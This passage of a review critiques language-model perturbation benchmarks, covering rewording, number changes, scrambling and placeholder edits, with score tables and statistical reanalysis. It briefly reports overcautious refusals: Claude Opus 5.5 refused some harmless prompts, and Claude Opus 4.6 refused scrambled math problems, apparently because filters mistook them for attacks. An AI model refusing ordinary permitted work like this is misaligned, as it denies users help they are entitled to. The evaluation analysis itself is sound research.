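To see whether this happens, Mancoridis and colleagues had seven models define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were right 94.2% of the time. Even when a model had defined a concept correctly, it failed to produce a valid example 40% of the time. When models had to recognise examples, about 27% of their answers were wrong, which the paper reports as a 55% failure rate because its scale counts guessing as 100%. The researchers judged from individual cases that people who understand a concept wouldn't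 make these mistakes, which is weaker evidence than a measured human error rate. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and today's models may do much better.

The same idea applies to a perturbation benchmark, which can change the task as well as the wording. Besides solving the marble problem, a model could write a new problem with the same solution, or identify which of three rewordings changes the answer. A list of phrases that signal subtraction would help little in writing a new problem.

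The causal solver, a program that reads marble problems, can get every family right without being able to read anything else, so a perfect score doesn't demonstrate a general ability to read or reason. How well a score supports such a claim depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Most defined the ability they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

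The eight recommendations in Bean and colleagues' review include testing separately for skills that a benchmark needs but isn't meant to measure, such as producing a required answer format, and checking whether errors come from the intended difficulty. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school math problems, generally valid for that kind of math but not clearly valid for logical reasoning as a whole. The review covers papers up to 2024. Most had only one main reviewer, and agreement was moderate on those that two people reviewed.

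Results from many real models can reveal a mismatch that reference solvers miss. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) estimates the abilities that best explain which models get which questions right. Across 100 models and 16 benchmarks with over 34,000 questions, it found two main dimensions, which Ai2 identifies as general reasoning and safety. BBQ, a test of social bias that people usually count as a safety benchmark, had a correlation of 0.85 with reasoning and almost none with safety. Its questions require keeping track of who did what, so a model can fail them by misreading.

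The designer of a perturbation benchmark could look for the same thing. If scores on the marble families almost perfectly matched scores on plain arithmetic, the benchmark would add little information about robustness. But this kind of analysis depends on differences between models, so a shortcut that all of them used equally would be hard to detect. The dimensions also depend on which benchmarks are included, and all 100 models date from March 2025 or earlier. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) adds that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data for which statisticians developed these methods. An exam usually has many more test-takers than questions, whereas BenchMIRT had over 300 questions for every model.

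## Benchmarks that reword standard questions and simple tasks

The quickest way to build a perturbation benchmark is to edit questions that already have an answer key, as Brittlebench, SCORE and *Same Question, Different Answers* do. *Humanity's First Exam* instead uses new tasks that people find easy, grouped in families of four. None of these papers reports tests on solvers known to take shortcuts, so the benchmark scores measure how much a model's results vary but not how it reaches its answers.

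### Typing noise, padding and paraphrases

Romanou and colleagues released Brittlebench in March 2026 and revised it in October. It applies 15 edits to existing benchmarks. They ran it on six multiple-choice benchmarks (MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, LogiQA and GPQA), on the programming problems of HumanEval, and on the grade-school math problems of GSM8K. The edits fall into four categories:

- **Word-level edits:** typos, missing words such as "of", merged words, split words, and two kinds of extra space.
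- **Padding:** five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the text.
- **Added text:** a persona for the model, an emotional appeal, or an explanatory restatement of the question.
- **Paraphrases:** rewordings by GPT-4o that change the vocabulary, the sentence structure, or anything that keeps the meaning.

This table gives the accuracy of six of the eight models on the original multiple-choice questions, and the points they lost under the most harmful edit in each category:

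| Model | Original accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

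Putting quotation marks around the text caused the largest drop, 21.6 points, which halved the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B. When the prompt also contained solved examples, the same quotation marks left the model at 10.7%, while random guessing would get over 20%. A score this far below chance probably means that the model gave answers the grading program couldn't parse. The program accepted only a letter inside a special answer tag, so some of the drop may come from answers that lacked the tag.

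Romanou and colleagues found similar evidence in another experiment, which tested whether step-by-step reasoning protects Claude Opus 4.5 from typos, missing words and extra spaces. This time they left out any question with an unreadable answer. Without step-by-step reasoning, the model lost an average of 2.8 points, compared with 5.1 for the same three edits in the main results. The two analyses also weight the benchmarks differently, which may explain part of the gap. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the loss only slightly, from 2.8 points to 2.4.

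GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning and scored below Qwen3-32B on the original questions, so its scores in the table are well below its best. It was also the only model that clearly scored lower on paraphrased questions.

For all eight models, typos did more harm than any paraphrase. But by default, each word had a 50% chance of a typo, a far higher rate than in most people's writing, while the paraphrases were ordinary, fluent questions. In a separate test on two of the models, accuracy fell fairly steadily as the number of typos rose. A fair comparison would match the amount of text that each edit changes, as the benign-edit baseline does. Romanou and colleagues point out that the paraphrases may also have made some questions easier.

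The judge model classified 99.8% of edited questions as keeping all the crucial information, but this figure covers only four word-level edits on six of the eight benchmarks. People rated the paraphrases separately, and about 98% of their ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5.

On HumanEval, word-level edits lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model copied the damaged words into its programs, writing "numbe r" for "number", so the programs wouldn't run. This is a real failure, but it doesn't show that the model misunderstood the problem.

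### Changed rankings and shares of variance

A single edit changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Even one swap between neighbours counts as a change, and the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models were less than 2 points apart on average. Rank correlation is a better measure of how much the ranking changed. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0.94 when two neighbours in a list of six swap places. Without solved examples in the prompt, it averaged 0.91 for extra spaces around punctuation, equivalent to about one swap, and 0.63 for line breaks at each end, a substantial reordering. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so we don't know how often repeating the original questions would have changed the ranking.

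Their estimates of the share of variance due to wording include this noise too. The estimates were about half for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. They also depend on the list of edits, because harsher edits would raise the share for every model. Wording accounted for more than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA, while question difficulty accounted for most of it on the other four multiple-choice benchmarks.

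Edits can also compound. When Romanou and colleagues applied two edits in a row to MMLU questions, Qwen3-8B lost up to about 45 points, and the order of the edits affected the result.

### Sixteen successes in a row

On 24 November, *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) announced Google's benchmark of simple tasks. Its 544 prompts form 136 families, each with an original and three variants. More than half of the families use images. The tasks include counting mugs, following arrows, sorting lists and obeying simple restrictions on what to write.

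The researchers ran every prompt six times on 18 models. This table gives pass^1, pass^4 and family pass^4, which takes 16 successes:

| Model | One try | Four out of four | Sixteen out of sixteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
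| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models score between 96% and 98% on one try and average 85.8% on the strictest measure. Each solved at least one prompt in every family. The researchers conclude that when leading models fail these tasks, they usually have the ability but don't use it consistently.

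GPT-6.2 Astra's score barely falls between one try and four, which suggests that it gets almost every prompt either right every time or wrong every time. It failed about 11 of the 544 prompts on nearly every attempt, and because these were spread over about 10 families, they account for almost all of its shortfall. A family counts as within the model's ability if the model solves any one of its four prompts, even if it fails another every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed all six times, and the other half from prompts it sometimes got right.

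The variants also change much more than the wording. In one family, the original question shows a sentence in coloured letters and asks for the colour of the second letter in each word. The variants ask for the third letter of each word on a neon sign, every vowel in a phrase, and the second consonant of each word on a whiteboard. Each has its own picture and answer. A model that fails only the neon sign variant may be sensitive to small changes, or the sign may be harder to read.

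Different models often fail the same variant, which supports the second explanation. In one spatial family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, and that prompt accounted for 78 of the family's 89 failed attempts. The variants were no harder than the originals on average, but the strictest score combines differences in difficulty with any effect of the edits.

### What goes wrong

A judge model attributed 73% of the wrong answers to errors in visual perception. The two most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). A second judge assigned the same cause in 84% of cases, but people only spot-checked the labels.

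More reasoning helped much less with images than with text. Increasing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high raised its sixteen-success score from 55.1% to 97.5% on math and symbol tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks.

About 8% of wrong answers came from solving a familiar version of a puzzle or accepting a false premise. These errors are the most relevant to shortcuts because a solver that answers from memory would make them too, but the benchmark doesn't score them separately.

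Refusals count as failures, and only Anthropic's models refused. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of attempts, which lowered its score on the strictest measure from 67.4% to 63.0%. Refusing a harmless question is unreliable behaviour, but it has little to do with how the question is worded.

### Choosing tasks that models fail

The researchers kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts. They then added two newer models to this calibration panel and kept a variant only if at least one of the seven models failed it at least once in four attempts. The panel therefore made 28 attempts at each variant. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of failing, the researchers would keep 76% of such variants. At a 1% failure rate, they would keep only 25%.

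The scores therefore don't estimate how often models fail simple questions in everyday use, and the paper acknowledges this. Models would probably score higher on a sample of simple tasks chosen without looking at any model's answers.

The filter could also affect the ranking. Three of the seven panel models came from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. None of the 18 models in the main results was on the panel, but new models may share weaknesses with older ones from the same company. If so, the benchmark would cover more weaknesses of Google's and Anthropic's models than of OpenAI's models, which took first, second and fourth place. Phang and colleagues saw a related effect when they filtered older benchmarks. A model did especially badly on items selected using a closely related model. One could roughly estimate the effect on this ranking by ranking the models again on the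 prompts that GPT-5.5, the OpenAI model on the panel, had failed.

Four human raters took a different test from the models. Each tried the original prompt of every family once, without a calculator or other tools, and 90.8% of their answers were right. Twelve of the 18 models scored higher on one try. The comparison favours people in one way, because the researchers had used the same ratings to discard the prompts that people found hardest. Before that, the raters' accuracy was 80.3%.

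No rater tried a variant or repeated a prompt, so there is no human score to compare with the headline measure. If people made independent errors at the same 9.2% rate on every prompt, they would get all four prompts in a family right 68% of the time, and 16 in a row 21% of the time. People would probably do better than this, since someone who has solved a problem once can usually solve it again. Still, these figures are low enough that we can't assume a person would score close to 100%.

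On the candidate prompts, people were most accurate on vision tasks (84%) and least accurate on math and symbol tasks (76%), while the order was reversed for models.

### Steady averages and unsteady answers

In three separate tests, *SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) gave models the same questions with ten different instructions, moved the answer options around, and repeated one prompt with five random seeds. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, AGIEval (a collection of exam questions) and MATH (competition problems).

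Their consistency rate is the share of answer pairs that agree, counting every pair of answers to the same question. If a model answers 7 to eight versions of the marble problem and 17 to the other two, 28 + 1 = 29 of the 45 pairs agree, so the rate is 64%. A score based on the share of answers that match the most common one would be 80%, so the two kinds of consistency score aren't interchangeable.

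Nalbandyan and colleagues tested nine models, all from 2024, so the results are mainly of historical interest. Each model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro varied by 1.3 to 15.2 points depending on the instructions. Moving the answer options changed the accuracy gap between the 405-billion- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models from 1 point to 12. When an identical prompt was repeated five times, the 8-billion-parameter version's accuracy varied by only 2.3 points, but it gave the same answer every time on 37.9% of questions.

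Some instructions changed more than the wording. Several asked the model to reason step by step and others didn't, so the spread includes the benefit of reasoning. Nalbandyan and colleagues excluded an instruction to reply with only a single letter because it greatly lowered every model's accuracy on the two multiple-choice benchmarks. It probably kept the models from working through the question. Excluding it is reasonable if the aim is to measure sensitivity to wording, but it would be better to do so before seeing the results.

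More recent models can still give inconsistent answers when questions are reworded. For *Same Question, Different Answers* (July 2026), Faghih and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini paraphrase questions using a random hint, such as to reorder the clauses or sound more formal. They discarded paraphrases that shared at least 80% of their words with the original. They kept the rest only if GPT-4.1 mini judged the meaning to be the same and a smaller model found that each version followed from the other.

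Average accuracy usually changed by less than 5 points, but many individual answers changed, as with GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3-1.7B's results on the original questions and its most common results across rewordings were equally accurate but differed on 23% of questions. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent, and so were those that reasoned before answering.

Faulty paraphrases may explain some of strong models' remaining sensitivity to rewording. On GSM8K, the automatic checks agreed with human judges 92.4% of the time, so a fair number of paraphrases may have changed the problem. Nearly every model that scored above 90% on the original problems lost between 4 and 6 points on average across the versions, as we would expect if the same few faulty paraphrases affected every model. When Faghih and colleagues also required GPT-5 to approve each paraphrase, the share of problems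 where GPT-4.1's result on the original wording differed from its most common result across versions fell from 3.1% to 2.0%. The share fell from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1 mini but stayed at about 13% for the much weaker GPT-3.5.

Faghih and colleagues conclude that stricter checks leave their findings intact, which holds for the weaker models. For the five models that scored at least 94% on this benchmark, the stricter checks reduced the apparent instability by 14% to 49%, and the remaining instability is small enough that variation between runs of the same wording could account for some of it. They always had the models choose the most probable token, but they didn't repeat any runs.

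### What the designs leave out

A solver that had memorised the answers to MMLU and could recognise its questions despite typos and rewording would get a perfect score on Brittlebench. The other two benchmarks built from public questions have the same weakness. Faghih and colleagues point out that models often fail the original question but solve a paraphrase, so memory of the exact wording can't explain all their results. But a model can also remember the substance of a question, and only an edit that changes the correct answer would expose that.

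*SCORE* detects one simple shortcut, which is always picking the same letter. Its answer-order test makes A the correct option for every question in one version, B in the next, and so on. A solver that always picks A would score 100% on the first version and 0% on the others.

*Humanity's First Exam* comes closest to including answer-changing edits, but it doesn't pair those edits with true rewordings. It keeps 432 of its prompts private. A partial-input test would be easy to add by hiding the images and checking whether models can still guess the answers.

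None of the four designs includes such a test or a set of reference solvers. The last row of this table lists the other main steps that each one omits:

| | Brittlebench | *Humanity's First Exam* | *SCORE* | *Same Question, Different Answers* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits used | Typing noise, padding, added text, paraphrases | New versions of a task, often with a new image | Different instructions, reordered options | Paraphrases |
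| Does the correct answer change? | No | In some families | No, only its letter | No |
| Control for sampling noise | None | Six runs of every prompt | Five runs of one prompt, reported separately | Most probable token, no repeated runs |
| Check against shortcuts | None | Most prompts are private | Correct option moves through every position | None |
| Newest models tested | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 | Llama 3.1, Mistral Large | GPT-4.1, Qwen3 |
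| Other steps omitted | Answer-changing edits, repeated runs, edits of matched size | True rewordings, separate scores for each kind of edit, human scores for whole families | Answer-changing edits, rewording of the questions themselves | Answer-changing edits, repeated runs |

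## Benchmarks that alter mathematical and causal problems

Mathematical and causal problems allow stronger edits than the typos and paraphrases in Brittlebench. A program can change the numbers and recalculate the answer, and a mathematician can change a condition so that the usual method fails. A benchmark can also remove familiar words that hint at the answer to a causal question, such as "smoking" and "cancer", without changing the probabilities.

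### Old problems with new numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) built *GSM-Symbolic* by turning 100 GSM8K problems into templates and having a program fill each one with new names and numbers 50 times. This produced 50 tests of 100 problems each. They checked that every template could reproduce its original answer, read ten samples from each template, and reviewed any problem that fewer than two models solved.

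They tested 25 models, and 21 of them did better on the original problems than they typically did on the variants. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. In harder versions, they added one or two conditions to each problem, or a clause that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
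|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

In one problem with an irrelevant clause, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

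Mirzadeh and colleagues' own results don't fully support their suggestion that the models couldn't reason logically and were instead reproducing steps from their training data. GPT-4o lost only 0.1 points with new names and numbers, and o1-preview did no worse with two extra conditions than without them. Some of the "irrelevant" clauses are also ambiguous. In one problem, the solver has to work out how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins if the buyer plans to donate some of each. A person might reasonably leave out the donated items, and the paper gives no human scores for comparison. Irrelevant text may also affect newer models less, since o4-mini did almost as well with irrelevant sentences as without them in Golsefid's tests on the same 100 seed problems.

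### Whether the scores really fell

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the open-weight models. Nineteen were less accurate on the variants than on the originals, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. Some results were very different from the published ones. Gemma-7b fell from 50.0% to 25.6% in the 2024 results, but only from 48.0% to 47.7% in the retest. The 2024 table probably contains copying errors, because in five cases, including Gemma-7b, it gives a model and its instruction-tuned version the same variant score.

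Variants of the same template aren't independent evidence, and a mixed-effects model allows for this by giving each template its own difficulty:

log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁v + uₜ

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, and p/(1 − p) is the odds. The variable v is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a variant. The fixed effects β₀ and β₁ are the same for all templates. The random effect uₜ measures how much easier or harder template t is than average for the language model under test. Because uₜ accounts for the template's difficulty, β₁ compares variants with the original from the same template.

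The result is easiest to read as an odds ratio, e^β₁. A ratio of 1 means the variants are no harder. A ratio of 0.5 means the odds of a correct answer are halved, so a model that would solve a problem 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1) would solve its variant 67% of the time (2 to 1). To estimate the uncertainty, Długosz and colleagues resampled whole templates 2,000 times.

Only 8 of the 20 models had a statistically significant change, and that count is not corrected for testing 20 models at once. Judging by the confidence intervals, phi-2's 20-point drop is probably the only change that would remain significant after such a correction.

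But the other 12 models may still have been affected. Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost 7.1 points, which wasn't significant because the comparison used only 100 original problems. Nineteen models moved in the same direction, which suggests that the variants were somewhat harder. This is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because all the models answered the same 100 originals.

One possible reason is that the variants contain larger numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues argued that the increase was small and that models could handle the arithmetic. When Gemma2-9b-it wrote out its solutions, 98.9% of its equations were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. But this difference grows with the number of equations. If a problem takes four, the chance of getting all of them right falls from 95.7% to 93.4%.

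Długosz and colleagues therefore measured each problem's "number load" by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in its text. The marble problem, with 12 and 5, has a load of 1.78. With 1,203 and 487, it would be 5.77. They then added this load, γ, to the model:

log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁v + β₂γ + uₜ

Now β₁ shows whether variants are harder than originals with the same number load. These are the odds ratios for the eight models that had changed significantly:

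| Model | Before controlling for numbers | After | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 0.23 | 0.31 | Yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.33 | 0.59 | No |
| gemma-2b | 0.42 | 0.49 | No |
| gemma-2-9b | 0.43 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Mathstral-7B | 0.47 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.49 | 0.45 | Yes |
| gemma-7b-it | 0.50 | 0.58 | No |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.50 | 0.66 | No |

Four of the eight drops are no longer significant, but larger numbers don't necessarily explain all four. The ratio for gemma-2b hardly changed, so most of its estimated drop remains, though the estimate is less certain. Larger numbers explain more of the drop for Phi-3.5-mini.

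When phi-2 wrote a short program to do the arithmetic instead of doing it itself, it scored 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the variants, so its earlier drop probably came from arithmetic. For gemma-2b, the drop disappeared when the solved examples in the prompt listed the known quantities first. The researchers suggest that this helped the model keep track of what each number referred to. But gemma-2b scored only 12% on the originals with that prompt, compared with 21% with a similar prompt without the lists, which left less room for a drop.

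### The original authors' reply

Mirzadeh and colleagues responded to an earlier statistical criticism in a revised appendix. They had used a one-sample t-test, which treats the original score as exact when comparing it with the average of the 50 variant scores. For Gemma2-9b, that average has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so even a one-point drop would count as significant. But the original score comes from only 100 problems and has a standard error of more than 3 points. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected in 2025 that a test should allow for uncertainty in both scores.

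The reply accepts that the drops aren't significant under those assumptions, but rejects the assumptions. It argues that a true reasoner will either solve a problem every time, whatever names it contains, or fail every time. The appendix compares this to a pupil who can answer all ten easy questions on a test and none of the ten hard ones, and so always scores 10 rather than sometimes 8 and sometimes 12. Any variation in a model's results between renamed versions of a problem would then count against it.

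This is a reasonable argument about stability, since a model that solves a problem with one name and fails it with another is unreliable. But it doesn't show that scores fell on the variants, or that models had memorised the originals. People might not meet this standard either. Mirzadeh and colleagues believe that people vary very little on such simple problems, but they didn't measure this.

### Edits that break the method

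A model can solve every variant of a GSM-Symbolic template with a memorised method, because only the names and numbers change. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by editing 279 of the hardest problems in MATH in two ways. The original method still works after a simple edit but not after a hard one. Both kinds of edit change the answer while altering as little of the text as possible. Twelve PhD students wrote the edits, and a second person checked each answer.

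In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them are chosen at random. The probability that the three sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a set order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. The second presenter must therefore be in the middle, which lowers the probability to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced this condition to the original one and answered 1/12.

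Here are the scores for some of the 18 models, in percent:

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

The simple edits clearly exposed memorisation in MetaMath-13B, an older math model. On problems from MATH's public training set, its accuracy fell from 32.3% on the originals to 7.3% after simple edits. On problems from the test set, it scored 5.2% on the originals and 7.8% after the edits. The stronger models showed no comparable drop.

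The drop on hard edits is more difficult to interpret because those problems are also harder. An edit might raise the degree of a polynomial, for example, or make numbers too large for trial and error. A model that fully understood both versions might still make more mistakes on the second.

Huang and colleagues therefore read some of the wrong solutions. In a sample of 20 errors, they attributed about 40% of o1-mini's and about 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorised methods or assumptions. With so few cases, the true share for o1-mini could be roughly 20% to 60%. Repeating the original answer was less common, making up under 10% of errors on the hard edits for 15 of the 18 models.

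Another experiment put the original problem and its solution in the prompt. Nearly all models improved on the simple edits. On the hard edits, the example helped large models with some problems and misled them on others, so most gained less than 5 points overall. The problems were the same with and without the example, so the new mistakes can't be due to harder problems. Some could be due to chance, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the altered seating problem in only half of 20 attempts.

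These models are now obsolete, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. To test whether newer models fail on the hard edits because they reuse a memorised method or because the problems are harder, a designer could add control problems that are equally hard but have no familiar original. A model that did worse on the hard edits than on the controls would probably be using the memorised method.

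### Scrambled competition problems

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applies 13 transformations to the text of problems from AIME 2024 and 2025, a US mathematics competition, while keeping the problems and their answers the same. Some transformations reverse the letters in each word or alternate the words of two different problems. Others write the text up and down the columns of a grid, or replace words with their opposites and supply a list of what each one means. A program can undo every transformation exactly, and the prompt explains how to undo all but one, which only adds pairs of "not".

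The average drop in accuracy was 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among the open-weight models, it was 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy dropped 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. The researchers suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attack.

A model has to unscramble a problem before it can solve it, so a low score may be a poor measure of its mathematical ability. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% on the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth across the rows of a grid, but 65% on the same problems when it ran up and down the columns. Unscrambling also uses some of the 32,000 tokens allowed for reasoning, and reaching that limit counted as a failure. Asking models only to restore the text would show how much of the drop comes from unscrambling.

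High scores are also ambiguous. GPT-5.4's small drop shows that it can handle strange text, but the problems are public, so it could still be recalling their answers.

Golikov and colleagues studied reasoning without scrambling by giving models several unrelated problems in one prompt and grading only the last. All the open-weight models did worse as the number of earlier problems grew. While working on the last problem, the models they examined directed 10% to 16.5% of their attention in the middle and late layers to the earlier ones. The researchers think this causes the decline, but attention measurements alone can't establish that. A better test would be to block attention to the earlier problems and check whether accuracy recovers.

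The benchmark's results don't include any models from the second half of 2026. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026), published in November, also uses smaller or older models, such as Qwen3.5-4B and gpt-oss-120b. Its competition data label problems that a model always solves in their original form. A problem is labeled "robust" if the model's accuracy falls by at most 10 points under each of seven kinds of rewrite, and "spurious" if it falls by at least 25 points under any of them. One kind of rewrite adds a contradiction, so the right response is to report that no solution exists. A problem could therefore be labeled "spurious" because the model missed a contradiction, even if the model handles every rewording correctly.

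### Replacing names with placeholders

Familiar words in a causal question can suggest the answer. A model asked whether smoking raises the risk of cancer could answer yes without using the probabilities in the question. *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) tests for this by replacing such words with placeholders like X₁ and X₂.

Their main source was CLadder, a set of yes/no questions that supply probabilities and are based on known causal relationships. They used three types of question: what we can expect after observing something, what would happen if we intervened, and what would have happened if things had been different. These are the average scores of five small models, where chance is about 50%:

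| Question type | Real names | Placeholders | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 50.8% | 51.2% | −0.4 |
| Intervention | 61.8% | 54.2% | 7.6 |
| Counterfactual | 56.0% | 53.4% | 2.7 |

Nine larger models lost an average of 6.7 points on the intervention questions when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, which reasoned first, lost 3.2 points, though about 20% of its outputs had no usable answer.

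The main alternative explanation is that placeholders make the questions harder to read. One question gives the chance that an alarm rings for people who drink coffee and for people who don't, then asks whether drinking coffee increases it. The program replaced "drinking" with X₂ but did not replace "drink", so the final question became "Will X₂ coffee increase the chance of ringing X₁?" and a reader has to guess what X₂ means.

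Yu and Zhou argue that such flaws can't explain the overall pattern, because if placeholders were simply confusing, scores on observation questions should have fallen too. But the models were already guessing on those questions, so their scores could hardly fall. The same problem affects their other main control, a set of CLadder questions that use invented words from the start. Replacing the invented words made almost no difference, but the models that still gave varied answers were scoring near chance before the replacement.

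Differences between topics are better evidence that models rely on word associations. On intervention questions, scores fell by an average of 21.3 points for stories about vaccines and 12.1 for stories about smoking, but rose by 8.8 points for stories about water. A clearer test would replace the familiar words with equally readable ones that don't suggest an answer. If accuracy fell as much as it does with placeholders, readability wouldn't be the cause.

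Failing on placeholders doesn't always show that a model lacks the ability. Qwen2.5-14B correctly answered 72.2% of the intervention questions with placeholders when the prompt included five solved examples with real names. Without examples, it had scored only 64.0% on the questions with real names.

The drops were much larger on two multiple-choice benchmarks of everyday cause and effect. The nine larger models fell from 91.6% to 62.0% on CRASS and from 81.1% to 63.0% on e-CARE. But on these benchmarks the program replaced all the nouns, which often removed information needed for the answer. For example, a question might ask what would have happened if a woman had dropped a pillow instead of a glass. Once "pillow" and "glass" become X₂ and X₃, nobody can tell whether anything would have broken. Such an edit changes the question's meaning, so failing the new question isn't evidence of a shortcut.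 CLadder questions are a fairer test because the probabilities remain in the text.

### Similar questions with opposite answers

*CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) contains pairs of questions in which both questions are about the same three events. In one pair, the answer to "Do higher umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon?" is no, and the answer to "Does the monsoon increase both umbrella sales and traffic jams?" is yes. One question from each pair goes into the training data and the other into the test.

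A model that copies the answer from the most similar training question should therefore be wrong every time. Half of the pairs reverse the pattern to stop models from relying on the form of the question instead. For example, typing practice improves typing speed during "city budget week", but city budget week doesn't cause the practice or the speed.

Wang and colleagues trained one model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, in three ways. The benchmark has three parts, named after how the events are related: through a common cause (confounder), in a sequence (chain) or through a common effect (collider).

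| Training | Confounder | Chain | Collider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9% | 61.2% | 62.9% |
| Answers only | 52.4% | 63.9% | 65.5% |
| Reasoning steps and answers | 89.2% | 69.0% | 85.6% |
| Reasoning steps gradually dropped from the training target | 90.0% | 75.7% | 84.9% |

After answer-only training, the model scored within 3 points of the untrained model, so it seems to have learned little from the answers, either good or bad. The researchers attribute its low scores to matching similar questions, but a model that consistently did this would score near 0%, and this one stayed above 50%.

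The gains from reasoning steps could also come from memorization. The steps describe how the three events are related, and the test questions are about the same events. In training on the first umbrella question, the model could memorize that umbrella sales don't cause traffic jams and that the monsoon affects both, which would help it answer the second question without any new causal reasoning. Testing it on events absent from training would rule this out.

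A solver could also rely on word associations. "Typing practice" and "typing speed" are clearly related, while "city budget week" is unrelated to either, so a solver that says yes when the events seem related would get both typing questions right. Combining the pairs with readable but uninformative names and stating the causal relationships in the question would make this shortcut less useful.

In a further test, the researchers added irrelevant text before the reasoning steps in the training data. Accuracy fell by an average of 16.1 points for the model trained on full reasoning and by 9.2 for the one whose training gradually dropped the steps. The second model's training drops the earliest text first, which is where the irrelevant text was, so its smaller loss may not reflect better causal reasoning.

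### What each design rules out

The benchmarks block different shortcuts, so a model could pass one and fail another:

| Design | Memorised answers | Memorised methods | Word associations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic, new numbers | Mostly ruled out, since most answers change | Not ruled out | Names change, but words that suggest an operation remain |
| GSM-Symbolic, irrelevant clause | Mostly ruled out | Catches methods that use every number | Catches some, such as subtracting after "smaller" |
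| MATH-Perturb, simple edits | Ruled out for the original answer | Not ruled out | Not ruled out |
| MATH-Perturb, hard edits | Ruled out for the original answer | Rules out the original method, but also adds difficulty | Not ruled out |
| Robust Reasoning Benchmark | Not ruled out | Not ruled out | Not ruled out once the model has restored the text |
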